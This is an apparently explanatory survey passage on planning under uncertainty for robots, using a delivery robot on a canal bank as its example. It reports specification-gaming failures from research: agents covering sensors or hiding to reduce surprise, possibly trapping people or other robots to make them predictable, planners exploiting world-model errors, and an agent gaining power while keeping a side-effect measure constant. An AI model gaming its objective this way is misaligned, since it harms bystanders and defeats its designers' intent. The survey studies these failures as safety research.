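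| Option | Goal term | Information gain | Risk | Ambiguity | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it muddy | 1.20 | 0 | 0.51 | 0.69 | 1.20 |
| Wipe it | 1.20 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.84 |
| Cover it | 0.11 | 0 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.11 |

Both ways of splitting G give the same totals. The robot correctly prefers a clean sensor to a muddy one, but it prefers a covered sensor to both because a covered sensor always gives the preferred reading.

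Designers can attach the preferences to states instead. *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (2024) gives that version as KL(F(s | a) ‖ T(s | a)) + E[H(F(o | s))], where F is the forecast and T the target. None of the three options moves the canal, so all have a risk of 0.51. Covering the sensor still scores best, with a total of 0.51 against 0.84 for wiping it, because a constant reading has no ambiguity even though it contains no information. Wiping the sensor scores better only if the planner looks far enough ahead to count what the robot could do with an accurate reading.

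Supporters of active inference often present G as what follows when an agent that minimizes free energy now also plans to minimize it later. Free energy in the present is an upper bound on surprise. Millidge and colleagues carry its formula forward in time and get something else:

−E[ln p̃(o | x)] + E[KL(Q(x | o) ‖ Q(x | π))]

Here the information gain has a plus sign, so a plan scores worse if it would change the agent's beliefs. Subtracting the expected information gain from this expression gives G. One subtraction is enough to reverse the sign because the goal term also changes, from ln p̃(o | x) to ln p̃(o). The drive to explore is therefore an addition that theorists made to free energy. It may still be useful, but it does not follow from minimizing surprise alone.

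Millidge and colleagues propose a different objective, the divergence between a forecast of what will happen and a model of what should happen, KL(Q(o, x | π) ‖ p̃(o, x)). This equals G minus the ambiguity term, and it keeps the information gain. In the sensor example, the cover still scores best, and the muddy and clean sensors tie at 0.51 because the objective rewards noise as much as information.

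### Capturing information

An agent that sees only part of its surroundings can lower its surprise by looking away from whatever is unpredictable. *Information is Power* (Rhinehart, Wang et al., 2021) describes a small world with an empty room and a busy one, where particles move until the agent tags them. The agent sees only the area around it. When trained with SMiRL on these partial observations, it often hid in the empty room.

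Their alternative works on the agent's belief q_t(z) about the whole latent state, including things out of view. They compare it with q̄(z), the average belief over the episode so far:

r = −KL(q_t ‖ q̄)

A particle moving out of sight keeps changing the agent's belief until the agent tags it, so the agent has a reason to find the particles and stop them. Rhinehart and colleagues compared this reward with several others in the two rooms and in a shooting game with approaching monsters.

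| Reward | Formula | Particles stopped | Monsters shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information capture | −KL(q_t ‖ q̄) | 95% | 28.2 |
| Niche creation (surprise over beliefs) | E[log q̄] | 50% | 10.0 |
| Certainty | −H(q_t) | 6% | 7.2 |
| Information gain about the state | KL(q_t ‖ prediction) | 0% | 0.2 |
| SMiRL on observations | log p(o) | 25% | 7.6 |
| Random actions | none | 61% | 14.2 |

Each method had three training runs and 150 test episodes. Policies with privileged information stopped 98 percent of the particles and shot 28.0 monsters, so information capture, which used no task reward, came close to the best possible result. SMiRL did worse than random actions on both tasks, as expected of an agent that avoids the things it could control. The agent rewarded for information gain kept a monster in the middle of its view and hardly ever shot.

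However, the information-capture formula does not penalize an agent for staying uncertain. The divergence is zero, its best value, whenever the belief stays the same, so a robot can achieve it by sitting in the fog with an unchanging, very uncertain belief about its surroundings.

The agent also can't reduce its uncertainty about something its model leaves out. The delivery robot's world model, for example, was trained on runs on paving and includes no canal. Rhinehart and colleagues dealt with this problem by training a separate exploration policy, which went wherever an ensemble of models disagreed, so that the world model would learn that the particles existed.

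### Seeking the unknown

Curiosity rewards surprise instead of penalizing it, using r = −log p(s). Its best-known failure is the noisy-TV problem, in which an agent stays in front of a random signal because the signal remains surprising.

Rewarding what the agent learns about its model avoids this in principle. If θ now stands for the world model's parameters and h for the history so far, the expected gain from an observation o is E[KL(p(θ | o, h) ‖ p(θ | h))]. The agent gets no reward for watching a fair coin being flipped once it knows the coin is fair. An agent whose only goal is this gain is called a knowledge-seeking agent. On the bank, it would roll downhill toward the canal, because its data covers the canal less well than anything else nearby. A long planning horizon would restrain it a little, since a sunken robot learns nothing more, but the objective contains no other penalty for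 sinking.

An agent could also try both directions and keep whichever works. Hugessen and colleagues do this with a bandit algorithm, which divides its trials between options while it learns which is best. Before each episode it chooses whether to minimize or maximize surprise, and afterwards it receives the feedback

f = |(H − H_random) / H_random|

where H is the entropy of the states visited in that episode and H_random is the entropy for random actions. The idea is that an agent whose entropy differs a lot from a random one's must be exerting control.

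The feedback measures how much influence the agent has, but not whether that influence is useful. The bandit chose well in the maze, in Tetris and on a large map of butterflies, where its agent caught more than half of them. On a small map, random wandering already catches most of the butterflies, so the agent showed its influence by avoiding them. In games such as Seaquest, the score had little to do with either raising or lowering entropy.

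A delivery robot that thrashed about on the bank could get as much feedback as one that drove home. The bandit also needs many episodes to choose, but the robot has only one. Hugessen and colleagues suggest switching within an episode as future work.

### The dark-room problem

For an agent that only minimises surprise, a dark and empty room would be ideal. *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses this objection as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. The information theorist sees a dilemma. If the agent measures surprise by how often each raw sensation occurs, it should block out its senses or find the dullest place it can. But if it may interpret its sensations in any way, almost any behaviour reduces surprise, so the principle of minimising surprise rules out almost nothing.

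The physicist replies that surprise depends on the agent's model, m. In a dark room, the entropy of the sensations alone, H(s), is low, but the average surprise under the agent's model, H(s | m), can still be high. For example, if a robot's model gives a uniformly grey image a probability of 1 percent, every grey image has a surprise of 4.6, however long the grey lasts. Cave animals do live in dark rooms, which the physicist explains by saying that evolution has fitted their models to caves. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* relies on the same distinction and calls the problem a misapprehension.

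That reply works for an agent whose expectations do not change. But SMiRL refits its density after every observation, so its agents can get used to a dark room, as the agents in Rhinehart and colleagues' experiment apparently did.

Sun and Firestone revived the objection in *The Dark Room Problem* (2020). They aimed it at predictive processing, a family of theories in which the mind's core aim is to minimize prediction error. They argue that hunger doesn't solve the problem, because hunger is easy to predict. They quote the philosopher Colin Klein on lying still with eyes shut: "I will get more and more hungry, and then die."

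They are also wary of the idea that people leave dark rooms because they predict that they will leave. They compare it to the behaviourist B. F. Skinner's claim that people talk to themselves because they find it reinforcing. They write that such explanations are either false or so flexible that they fit any behaviour.

Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark reply in *Controlled Optimism* that organisms hold optimistic predictions, such as a prediction of adequate blood sugar even during a famine. An organism holds some of these so confidently that it acts to make them true instead of revising them. Seth, Millidge and colleagues appeal to expected free energy in their reply, *Curious Inferences*. An agent that minimizes error over a long period has to gather information now, even if its error rises for a while.

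Sun and Firestone, in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, were not persuaded. They doubt that anyone would stay in a dark room, even one with a drip and a thermostat that satisfied every bodily prediction. Which predictions count as optimistic depends on what the agent wants, but the theory was supposed to do without wants. They also ask whether the long period is a day, a lifetime or the history of a species. In a separate reply, Klein adds that a theory can fit all the behaviour and still be wrong about how brains produce it.

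The dispute is still open in psychology, but Sun and Firestone have the stronger argument on the point that matters for robots. Minimizing surprise gets an agent out of the dark room only if someone has given it suitable preferences. An engineer can legitimately supply them, since specifying goals is part of the job. The safety then comes from those preferences, and choosing them carelessly removes it.

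Sun and Firestone also raise a problem with pessimistic predictions. A person who expects to drink too much tonight may ask friends to step in. If predictions were also goals, that person would drink more to fulfill the prediction. A robot whose world model predicts a 90 percent chance of sliding into the canal must not treat that forecast as a target. It needs one model of what will probably happen and another of what should happen. Millidge and colleagues' alternative objective separates the two in this way.

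### Making the world predictable by the wrong means

Covering a sensor is the easiest way to reduce surprise. The robot can do this without a mechanical cover by turning its cameras toward the bank or staying where the fog is thickest. Measuring uncertainty over hidden states removes some of the incentive, because the canal is part of the hidden state whether or not the robot observes it. But the sensor example shows that the ambiguity term can bring the incentive back.

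An agent can also reduce its uncertainty by stopping things around it from moving. Rhinehart and colleagues counted this as success in their experiments, where agents tagged particles, shot monsters and, in one three-dimensional room, pinned a bouncing box against a wall. They warn that several robots with this objective would probably learn to trap or disable one another. Such a robot might also learn to trap or destroy nearby living things, unless it estimated that cooperation would leave it less uncertain. Pedestrians are among the least predictable things on a footpath, and a delivery robot could make them more predictable by blocking a gate. So far, these risks are extrapolations from simulations.

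A density that keeps learning fails more slowly. Suppose the robot's record starts with 2,048 states of paving, as many states as in Berseth and colleagues' eight walks. Under the same counting rule, grass has a surprise of 7.6. The robot then stays on the bank and adds ten observations of grass a second. After 205 seconds, grass makes up half the record and its surprise has fallen to 0.7, the same as that of paving. From then on, the path is less familiar than the bank, although the bank is no safer than it was.

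Freezing the density prevents this drift but also stops the robot from learning that a harmless new surface is harmless. Sinha and colleagues recommend retraining after a recovery, which deliberately makes the bank familiar. Someone then has to mark which of the new states were mistakes, because the density alone doesn't distinguish them from other states the robot visits.

### Goals that lose their meaning

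A goal can also fail while every observation looks normal. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong calls the underlying problem model splintering. A designer defines a goal or safety rule using the features of a simplified model, and the definition works as long as those features occur together. In a wider range of situations, some features occur without the others, and the definition no longer determines what the agent should do.

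Suppose the robot's designers defined "on the path" by how the paving looks, at a time when only pedestrians used the path. The city then opens it to motor scooters at certain hours. The paving looks the same and the world model predicts the robot's movements as well as before, so the predictions of an ensemble still agree. But "on the path" used to mean both "on this surface" and "away from vehicles", and the robot has no instruction for when only one of them is true.

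Safety measures can splinter in the same way. One proposal limits an agent's side effects by requiring it to preserve its ability to achieve a range of other goals. In typical situations, a change in that ability indicates fairly well how much power the agent has gained, but Armstrong argues that in more general situations an agent can gain power while keeping the measure constant.

Splintering overlaps with being out of distribution, but neither implies the other. The grass bank is unfamiliar, but "get the parcel to the door undamaged" still means the same thing there. A goal can also splinter when nothing outside the agent has changed, if an update to the agent's model adds distinctions that the old one lacked. Reducing uncertainty about states and dynamics doesn't fix a splintered goal, because the goal itself is underspecified. Several reward models trained on the same data might disagree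 once the features separate, which would at least give the agent a signal to stop and ask.

### When reducing surprise leads to safety

Familiar states can be treated as safe only if the reference set contains almost no failures. The training runs for Seo and colleagues' simulated car met this condition, but logs from a working fleet would not. If one state in a thousand shows a collision and another one in a thousand shows a lay-by where robots wait out bad weather, both have a surprise of 6.9, because a density measures how often a state occurred and not how harmful it was. The designer therefore has to remove or label the failures, or add explicit penalties for known harms. Berseth and colleagues' combined reward, r_task + α · r_surprise, can include such penalties, and it reduced falls and deaths in their harder tasks.

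The 205-second calculation shows why the reference also has to stay fixed during the emergency. A person can extend the reference later, after checking the new states.

Which uncertainty the agent measures matters as much as what it compares that uncertainty with. The agent should measure its uncertainty about the world, including hazards out of view, so its world model has to represent those hazards. The designer should remove or separately penalize actions that only degrade the sensors. If other people or robots share the space, the designer also needs to limit how far the agent may restrict them, because none of these formulas includes such a limit.

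Minimizing surprise is best suited to settings where the danger comes mainly from disorder that the agent can resist. Surprise-minimizers did well when blocks were piling up or a humanoid was sliding toward a cliff, because doing nothing led to failure and failure looked unusual. When the agent is already at rest in a bad state, minimizing surprise helps only if that state is improbable under the fixed reference, and the agent may have to pass through even more unusual states to leave it.

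For the robot on the bank, a fixed density over its footpath runs comes closest to meeting these conditions. Paving is familiar, the runs were uneventful, and "undamaged parcel at the door" still means the same thing. Looking around first is worthwhile as long as the robot doesn't move toward the water. The weakness is that all the runs took place in clear weather. A density over position and surface would be as high at the road crossing as on the rest of the path, and only a density that also included visibility would show that the robot has never been there in fog.

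## Scoring action sequences of a fixed length

A planner can't try every possible sequence of actions to find a good one. Even if the delivery robot could only drive forward or reverse at a fixed speed, a two-second plan of 20 commands would have about a million versions, and real wheel commands vary continuously. Planners therefore sample some sequences, predict where each one leads, score the results and search further around the best ones.

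### The cross-entropy method

The usual search procedure is the cross-entropy method (CEM). To plan H actions, it works as follows:

1. Start with a normal distribution for each of the H actions.
2. Draw N sequences from these distributions.
3. Simulate each sequence in the world model and add up the predicted rewards.
4. Keep the sequences with the highest scores, known as the elite set.
5. Set the mean and spread of each distribution to those of the elite set, and return to step 2.

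The search stops after a fixed number of rounds and runs again each time the agent replans.

Suppose the first command in each sequence is a speed, drawn from a distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 metre per second. The planner draws 200 sequences. Most of the best 60 begin by reversing, and the first speeds in those 60 have a mean of −0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The planner uses these values to draw the next 200 sequences, so most of them also begin by reversing, and the search then refines how fast and how long to reverse.

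Random sampling would rarely find such a plan. If each of 20 commands is equally likely to go either way, about one sequence in a million reverses at every step. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) compared random sampling with CEM on the simulated runner HalfCheetah. Random sampling drew 2,500 sequences all at once, while CEM drew the same number in five rounds of 500. Both used the simulator itself as the model, so prediction errors played no part. CEM earned significantly more reward.

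### Carrying particles through an ensemble

A learned model that makes a single prediction per sequence doesn't show how uncertain the outcome is. Chua and colleagues addressed this with an algorithm called PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling). They trained five networks, each on its own random resample of the data, to predict a normal distribution over the next state. To score a sequence, PETS makes 20 copies of the current state, called particles, and assigns each to one of the networks. The network predicts a distribution for the particle's next state, PETS draws one state from it, and this repeats for H steps. The sequence's score is the total reward averaged over the 20 particles.

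In one version, each particle keeps the same network for the whole plan, so the planner can separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Suppose two particles that follow one network end up 0 and 2 cm along the path, while two that follow another end up at 9 and 11 cm. The variance within each network is 1 cm², which is the aleatoric part. The networks' averages are 1 and 10 cm, and the variance between them is 20.25 cm², which is the epistemic part. These parts add up to the variance of all four particles, 21.25 cm². In the other version, particles switch networks at random at every step, which mixes the two kinds together.

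PETS learned HalfCheetah with an eighth of the data Soft Actor-Critic needed, a leading algorithm that learns without a world model. The type of network mattered more than the way PETS passed uncertainty from step to step. Ensembles of networks that predict distributions did best on every task except balancing a pole on a cart, and a single network that predicts one outcome did worst.

However, PETS scores a plan by its average reward, so it does not avoid uncertainty. If half the particles earn 20 and the other half end in the canal and earn −10, the average is 5, and PETS prefers that plan to one that earns 4 for certain.

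### Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty

Radic Webster and Flach (2021), in *Risk Sensitive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning using Uncertainty Guided Planning*, changed the score that CEM uses inside PETS. For action sequence i, it becomes

Rᵢ = Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ) − βωᵢ

where ωᵢ is the sequence's uncertainty and β sets how much reward the agent will give up to avoid it. When β is 0, the method is the same as PETS. The uncertainty is the variance of the particles' predicted states, divided by a typical variance and averaged over all H steps and all D numbers that describe the state:

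ωᵢ = (1/D) Σ_d (1/H) Σₜ σ²_{d,t} / σ̄²_{d,t}

Here σ²_{d,t} is the variance of the d-th number after t steps, and σ̄²_{d,t} is the average of that variance in earlier simulated plans. An uncertainty of 1 therefore means "about as uncertain as usual".

The planner divides the variance at each step by the typical variance for that step. Predictions spread out over time, so without this normalization the last few steps would decide almost every comparison. Suppose the typical variance of the robot's position is 1 cm² after one step and 25 cm² after five. Plan A has variances of 4 and 25 at those steps, and plan B has 1 and 30. The raw totals are 29 and 31, so B looks more uncertain. After normalization, the averages are 2.5 for A and 1.1 for B, so A is more unusual, because its first step has four times the typical variance.

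The following invented example has three plans for the robot on the bank.

| Plan | Predicted reward | Uncertainty | Score, β = 0 | Score, β = 2 | Score, β = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut across the grass toward the address | 10 | 4 | **10** | 2 | −22 |
| Reverse up the bank to the path | 7 | 1 | 7 | **5** | −1 |
| Back up half a metre in its own tracks | 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 3 | **0** |

The choice changes at β = 1 and again at β = 6. If standing still has a reward of 0 and an uncertainty of 0.1, it scores highest whenever β is above 10, so a designer who keeps raising β for safety will eventually get a robot that stays on the bank. No value of β is right for every task, because β converts uncertainty into units of reward. If every reward doubles, β must also double to keep the same choices.

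Averaging over the horizon can also hide a dangerous step. If one step in a ten-step plan is ten times as uncertain as usual and the other nine are ordinary, the average is 1.9 times the usual uncertainty. A plan with twice the usual uncertainty at every step averages 2, so the planner chooses the plan with the highly uncertain step. Radic Webster and Flach describe a stricter approach that Kidambi and colleagues used for learning a policy from recorded data. It ends a simulated run with a heavy penalty as soon as the ensemble's predictions disagree too much.

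The particle variance in this method includes ordinary noise, so the penalty does not measure epistemic uncertainty alone. Radic Webster and Flach accept this because noise can also make a system hard to control. If the typical variance keeps updating, a robot that plans on the bank for several minutes would start to treat the level of uncertainty it has on grass as normal. A density model that keeps learning has a similar problem.

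### What the penalty cost on the cart-pole

Radic Webster and Flach tested the penalty on the cart-pole task, where a cart moves left and right to keep a pole upright. They collected data by moving the cart at random, then deleted every transition in which the pole leaned more than 6° to one side. They trained four networks on the remaining transitions and did not train them further during the test. CEM planned ten steps ahead using five rounds of 200 sequences with 12 particles each, or 120,000 predictions per decision. Chua and colleagues note that a robot should ideally decide within 50 milliseconds.

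The penalized planner spent fewer time steps in the deleted region, although the researchers never gave it the region's location. It also earned less reward, and β controlled the trade-off between the two. Both results varied less between the three training runs than without the penalty.

The physics of a cart-pole is symmetrical, so a pole leaning 7° to the deleted side is no more dangerous than one leaning 7° to the other. The agent therefore lost reward by avoiding states that were unfamiliar but not especially harmful. The experiment also tested prevention more than recovery, because familiar states lay right next to the deleted region, whereas an agent far from its training data has no familiar states nearby to move toward. In one of the paper's illustrations, planning starts exactly on the boundary, and the sampled plans shift toward the familiar side within five rounds.

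### Penalizing novelty instead of disagreement

The penalty doesn't have to come from an ensemble. Jing and Boularias (2025), in *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection*, used the reconstruction loss of an autoencoder, which is an encoder and a decoder trained together. They trained the autoencoder on the same images as the world model, after a general-purpose vision network had converted them into latent states. CEM then looks for the sequence with the lowest cost

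L = L_goal + w Σₜ L_rec(zₜ)

where L_goal is the distance between the last predicted latent state and that of a goal image, L_rec is the reconstruction loss of each predicted state zₜ, and w is the weight of the novelty penalty.

In simulation, a robot arm pushed loose particles into a target shape, pushed a rope, or moved a piece of cloth. Jing and Boularias deliberately kept the training sets small, with as few as 100 sequences of five images for the cloth. They measured success by the Chamfer distance, which compares each point of the final shape with the nearest point of the target. The table shows how much each penalty weight changed that distance compared with planning without a penalty, so negative figures are improvements.

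| Weight w | Particles | Rope | Cloth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | +8% | **−27%** | −20% |
| 0.25 | **−7%** | −18% | **−42%** |
| 0.375 | −6% | −16% | −11% |
| 0.5 | −1% | −7% | −34% |

The best figure for each task, in bold, is somewhat optimistic because the researchers picked the best weight from the same results they report. Each figure averages only five scenes, which may explain why the cloth results rise and fall as the weight increases. Still, 11 of the 12 settings with a penalty beat planning without one. Jing and Boularias suspect that a large weight leaves the goal with too little influence, as a large β does.

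Like the state-only density in Seo and colleagues' simulated car, this score has the weakness of ignoring the action that led to the predicted state. If the robot's model wrongly predicts that a slide downhill ends on the path, the autoencoder reconstructs the predicted path very well and the plan gets no penalty.

### Planning for the worst model

Instead of subtracting a penalty, a planner can score each plan under every model in the ensemble and keep only the lowest score. Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, used this approach in a driving method called robust imitative planning. Each model in their ensemble learns from expert driving and estimates q_k(y | x), the probability density that an expert would follow path y in scene x. The planner chooses the path that maximizes

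min_k log q_k(y | x) + log p(G | y)

where the second term is high for paths that end near the goal G. It searches with gradients instead of CEM, repeatedly adjusting the path in the direction that raises the score.

For example, suppose three models assign one path log-probabilities of −1, −1 and −12, and another path −6, −7 and −6. The first path has the better average, −4.7 against −6.3, but the worst-case planner chooses the second because its lowest score is −7 rather than −12. If the third model's score for the first path were −20, the average would also favour the second path. Averaging logarithms is therefore fairly cautious, since one model that assigns a path a very low probability can pull the average down.

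Filos and colleagues tested the method on CARNOVEL, a set of tasks they built in the driving simulator CARLA. All the training data came from one town, and the tests used roads unlike any in that data, including hills, roundabouts and turns that were not right angles. A run succeeded if the car reached its destination without breaking a rule or crashing.

| Score used for planning | Unusual turns | Hills | Roundabouts |
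|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 74% | 70% | 20% |
| Best score in the ensemble | 69% | 75% | 6% |
| Average score | 84% | 98% | 38% |
| Worst score | 87% | 88% | 42% |

Averaging and worst-case scoring both did better than a single model on all three kinds of road. The standard errors, about 14 percentage points each for the unusual turns, are too large to tell which of the two is better. Using the best score from any model did poorly on roundabouts, where the planner succeeded in only 6 percent of runs.

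Even the worst-case planner failed in 58 percent of roundabout runs. Filos and colleagues conclude that measuring uncertainty and planning around it is not always enough to recover. Every model was trained on a town without roundabouts, so the planner could only pick the path with the highest worst-case score across the models.

Worst-case scoring can also let one badly trained model control every decision. Adding models can lower the minimum score but never raise it, so a larger ensemble can make the planner more pessimistic about the same situation. Filos and colleagues suggest a softer alternative, averaging over a low-scoring fraction of the models. A planner can do the same with particles. *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (2020) builds on PETS and gives each particle its own predicted reward, so a planner can consider the bad outcomes separately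 from the average.

### Learning which actions are cautious

*Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2025) applies this softer kind of pessimism to uncertainty about the reward. The effects of the agent's actions are known, but their rewards are uncertain. The researchers train many networks on familiar experience to predict rewards. The k-of-N method then repeatedly draws N of these networks at random, finds the k that give the current policy the lowest value, and improves the policy against their average. With k equal to N, this is ordinary averaging, and 1-of-20 is close to planning for the worst case.

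In the simplest test, the agent sees a handwritten digit and earns 1 for choosing the matching action out of ten. An eleventh action, which amounts to asking for help, always earns 0.25. After training on digits, the agent sees handwritten letters or photographs of clothing. A conventional agent that relies on a single reward network asks for help with less than 2 percent of the clothing images, because the network nearly always predicts a higher reward for some digit than for asking for help.

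The 1-of-20 policy asked for help with 29 percent of clothing images when one policy had to cover the whole set. When the method planned for one image at a time, it asked for help with 89 percent of clothing images and 68 percent of letters. A network whose predictions are pessimistic on average across thousands of images may still make an optimistic prediction for a particular shoe. Planning for a single image can instead use the networks with the most pessimistic predictions for that image. On ordinary digits, even the most cautious policies asked for help less than 2 percent of the time.

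The agent was not told that the eleventh action was safe. In one variant, a signal showed whether help was available, and asking when it was unavailable was the worst possible choice. The cautious policies never made that mistake. In a small driving game, obstacles appeared only beside the road during training and on the road afterward. The cautious policies slowed down and hit fewer obstacles, while the policies that planned for the average almost always drove at full speed.

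The agent still needs enough experience to recognize a safe option. When Mohammedalamen and colleagues trained on 1 percent of the digits and added noise to the rewards, pessimism produced no caution, because the networks had not yet learned that asking for help reliably brings reward. With 10 percent of the digits, pessimism produced even more caution than with all of them. On the grass bank, a pessimistic planner would choose to stop and wait only if the robot had stopped often enough in training to learn that stopping is harmless.

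The current version of k-of-N also stores a separate entry for every state and assumes that the agent knows exactly where each action leads. The robot on the bank doesn't know this, because it doesn't know how its wheels will grip. Its planner would need to be pessimistic about both whether the robot will slide and how much damage a slide would do.

### How planners exploit errors in the model

All these scores rely on predictions, and searching for the highest score tends to select plans whose predicted scores are too high. If 200 plans would all really earn a reward of 5, and the model's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 1, the highest predicted reward will be about 7.7 on average. With 1,000 such plans, it would be about 8.2. CEM then samples more plans near the highest-scoring ones, including those that scored highest because of an error.

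*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) treats such plans as adversarial examples, which are inputs optimized to make a network fail. It cites a case from Boney and colleagues in which the predicted reward stayed high over successive rounds of planning while the true reward fell. *SAFER* (2026), a paper on planning for autonomous driving, says that optimizers tend to select plans that exploit a model's errors in regions it was not trained on. Plans can also exploit errors without leaving the training distribution. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) points out that errors that are rare in ordinary data become common among the plans an optimizer selects.

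World models do make errors of this kind. In *WorldOracle*, Duan, Chen and colleagues (2026) recorded real robots and human hands picking up fruit, hanging towels, pouring water and pulling drawers. They then gave seven world models the same starting images and actions, and compared the predicted videos with what really happened. About 40 percent of the recorded attempts in their main tests were failures. In one failure, the gripper missed the fruit, but a model's video showed a successful grasp.

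The models predicted the robot's own movements much better than their effects on objects. In the first 30 seconds on one robot, Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 out of 100 for arm position and 45.4 for object position. Accuracy also fell with time. The best model's overall score on that robot dropped from 86.1 over the first ten seconds to 63.4 over two minutes.

These tests didn't include a planner, so they don't measure how often an optimizer would pick an action sequence that the model wrongly predicts will succeed. The scores also count every kind of wrong prediction, not only false successes. But one false success among hundreds of candidates can be enough to mislead a planner. If most real grasps of a wet apple fail but the model predicts that one odd wrist angle will work, CEM will probably choose that angle.

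An uncertainty penalty helps only when the models disagree. If they all make the same error, the plan has high predicted reward and low uncertainty, so it scores well. Berger and colleagues found errors of this kind, in which the models falsely predicted a return to familiar states.

Researchers have tried several ways to limit exploitation:

- Retrain the model on the plans that fool it. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) repeatedly corrects the trajectories that its planner produces and adds them to the training data. This has to happen before an emergency, because a robot on a bank can't safely collect corrections for every bad idea.
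- Search only near the actions that a trained policy suggests. *Back on Track* (2026) finds that this reduces exploitation but does not eliminate it. It also gives less protection in an OOD state, where the policy's own suggestions may be poor.
- Use a less exploitative optimizer. Some researchers have found CEM comparatively robust to model error, perhaps because it averages over an elite set and so a narrow error has less influence. It isn't immune, however. *CriticJEPA* (2026) describes a planner with two levels of models in which CEM exploited the upper one.

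*Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (2026) counts a failure as a search error if another planner could have avoided it with the same model, cost function and amount of computation. The paper adapts CEM's action sampling to the models, which process actions in blocks of five. The adapted version succeeded more often than the original planners in all nine combinations of model and benchmark. This improvement probably requires a model that is fairly accurate where the search takes place. In states far from the training data, better search could just as easily find action sequences that score well only because the model is wrong.

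### When every plan looks equally uncertain

The penalty is useful only if some plans are less uncertain than others. Suppose the robot has slid far down the bank and its three plans now have uncertainties of 4.0, 4.1 and 3.9, with the same predicted rewards of 10, 7 and 4. With β = 2 the scores are 2, −1.2 and −3.8, so the robot cuts across the grass, just as it would with no penalty. It makes the same choice until β exceeds 60, when the third plan wins because its uncertainty is 0.1 lower than the first plan's, a difference that may well be noise. The planner is therefore choosing by predicted reward this far down the bank, where those predictions are least reliable.

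Some uncertainty measures make this more likely because they have a ceiling. The Jensen–Rényi divergence, for instance, stops rising once the models' predictions no longer overlap. Limiting predicted noise has a similar effect. Chua and colleagues found that the variance predicted by a single network is arbitrary outside the training data and sometimes collapses to zero or grows without limit, so they kept it between the lowest and highest values seen in training. This prevents a planner from seeking states where the predicted noise is wrongly low, but it also prevents predicted noise from continuing to rise as the robot moves further from its training data.

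The length of the plan also matters. If the path is five seconds away and the plan covers two, every sequence ends on the grass. Reversing uphill then scores no better than driving sideways unless the uncertainty measure falls gradually on the way back. A detector that only separates familiar states from unfamiliar ones does not provide this gradual decrease. Kidambi and colleagues' strict rule would also fail here, because every simulated run would end at its first step with the same penalty.

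### A goal missing from the training data

Planning can also fail because the world model mislocates the agent when it is at the goal. Li, Fei and colleagues found this by accident in *Dueling World Models* (2026), using a simulated maze of 13 by 13 cells. Each training run ended as soon as the agent touched the goal, so none of the 200,000 recorded transitions began with the agent standing on it. The model located the agent almost perfectly in every other cell, but placed it 10.5 cells away when it stood on the goal.

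So no imagined plan could end at the goal, and the planner's success rate was 0.00. When Li and colleagues let the agent walk through the goal during data collection, the success rate rose to 1.00 in every training run. The usual measures of the model's accuracy were excellent before and after the change, because they also used data that lacked the goal state.

A delivery robot could easily have the same gap if its logs stop when it arrives at a door. A novelty penalty would make this worse by penalizing the one state the robot is supposed to reach, and Jing and Boularias acknowledge that their method is biased against unseen states. Other models may generalize well enough to recognize a goal that is missing from their training data, so the failure in the maze is possible but not inevitable. The simplest check is to give the model an observation from the goal and see where it places the robot.

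Recovery has an advantage here because its goal is a familiar state, which the training data covers by definition. The robot's model can predict what the footpath looks like. Its predictions are weakest for the few metres of grass before the path, so the robot needs to check them against new observations as it crosses.

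## Deciding how many actions to carry out before planning again

The delivery robot on the bank has a plan of 20 commands for reversing to the path. At ten commands a second, it can carry out one command and plan again 0.1 seconds later, or carry out all 20 and drive for two seconds without using new observations. A shorter execution length lets it act on newer information but makes its course less steady. However, even replanning after every command won't make the robot look around before it moves if its planner only scores fixed sequences of actions.

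### Fresh observations and steady plans

If the robot reverses at half a metre per second and its wheels start to slip, an execution length of 1 lets it respond within about 5 cm of commanded travel. With an execution length of 10, it may keep spinning its wheels for a second. On grass, its predictions are likely to go wrong early in the plan.

Planning takes time, though. *Enter the Void* (Sundar, Luo and Wang, 2025) describes a planner that needs about 0.05 seconds per plan. That is half the time between plans if the robot replans after every command, and a sixth if it replans after every third.

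Constant replanning can also stop an agent from making progress. Suppose a bush stands between the robot and the path, and going round either side has the same predicted reward. The cross-entropy method samples action sequences at random, so the side it picks can change each time it replans. The robot may start left, replan, turn right, and end up facing the bush. Researchers call this dithering. Carrying out more actions before replanning reduces it, as does keeping the old plan unless a new one scores better by a set margin.

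### Why a fixed sequence never includes a look

Suppose the robot reaches two corridors in the fog. One leads home, for a reward of +10, and the other ends in a drop, for a reward of −10. The corridor home is equally likely to be on the left or the right. Looking has a reward of −1 and reveals which corridor leads home.

| Plan | If left leads home | If right leads home | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
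| Go left | 10 | −10 | 0 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Look, then go left | 9 | −11 | −1 |
| Look, then take the corridor that leads home | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Only the last plan is closed-loop. "Look, then go left" uses an action to get information and then ignores it, so a planner that compares fixed sequences never chooses to look. Replanning at every step would let the robot use the information once it had looked, but it still never looks, because its options have the same scores each time it replans. It either waits forever or enters a corridor at random, depending on how it breaks the tie.

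A planner that carries particles through an ensemble has the same problem, because every particle follows the same actions. Letting each particle choose its own actions causes the opposite error. The particles for which left leads home go left and the others go right, so the average is 10 even if the robot never looks, as if it already knew which way led home.

A closed-loop planner works out what it would do after each possible observation, so it correctly values information only for the reward that the information makes possible later, as *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains. Few agents plan this way because the number of situations to consider grows too quickly with planning depth. In one small example from the survey, where situations count as distinct if the agent has learned different things, the number is 4 to the power of the planning depth,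 or about a trillion for 20 steps.

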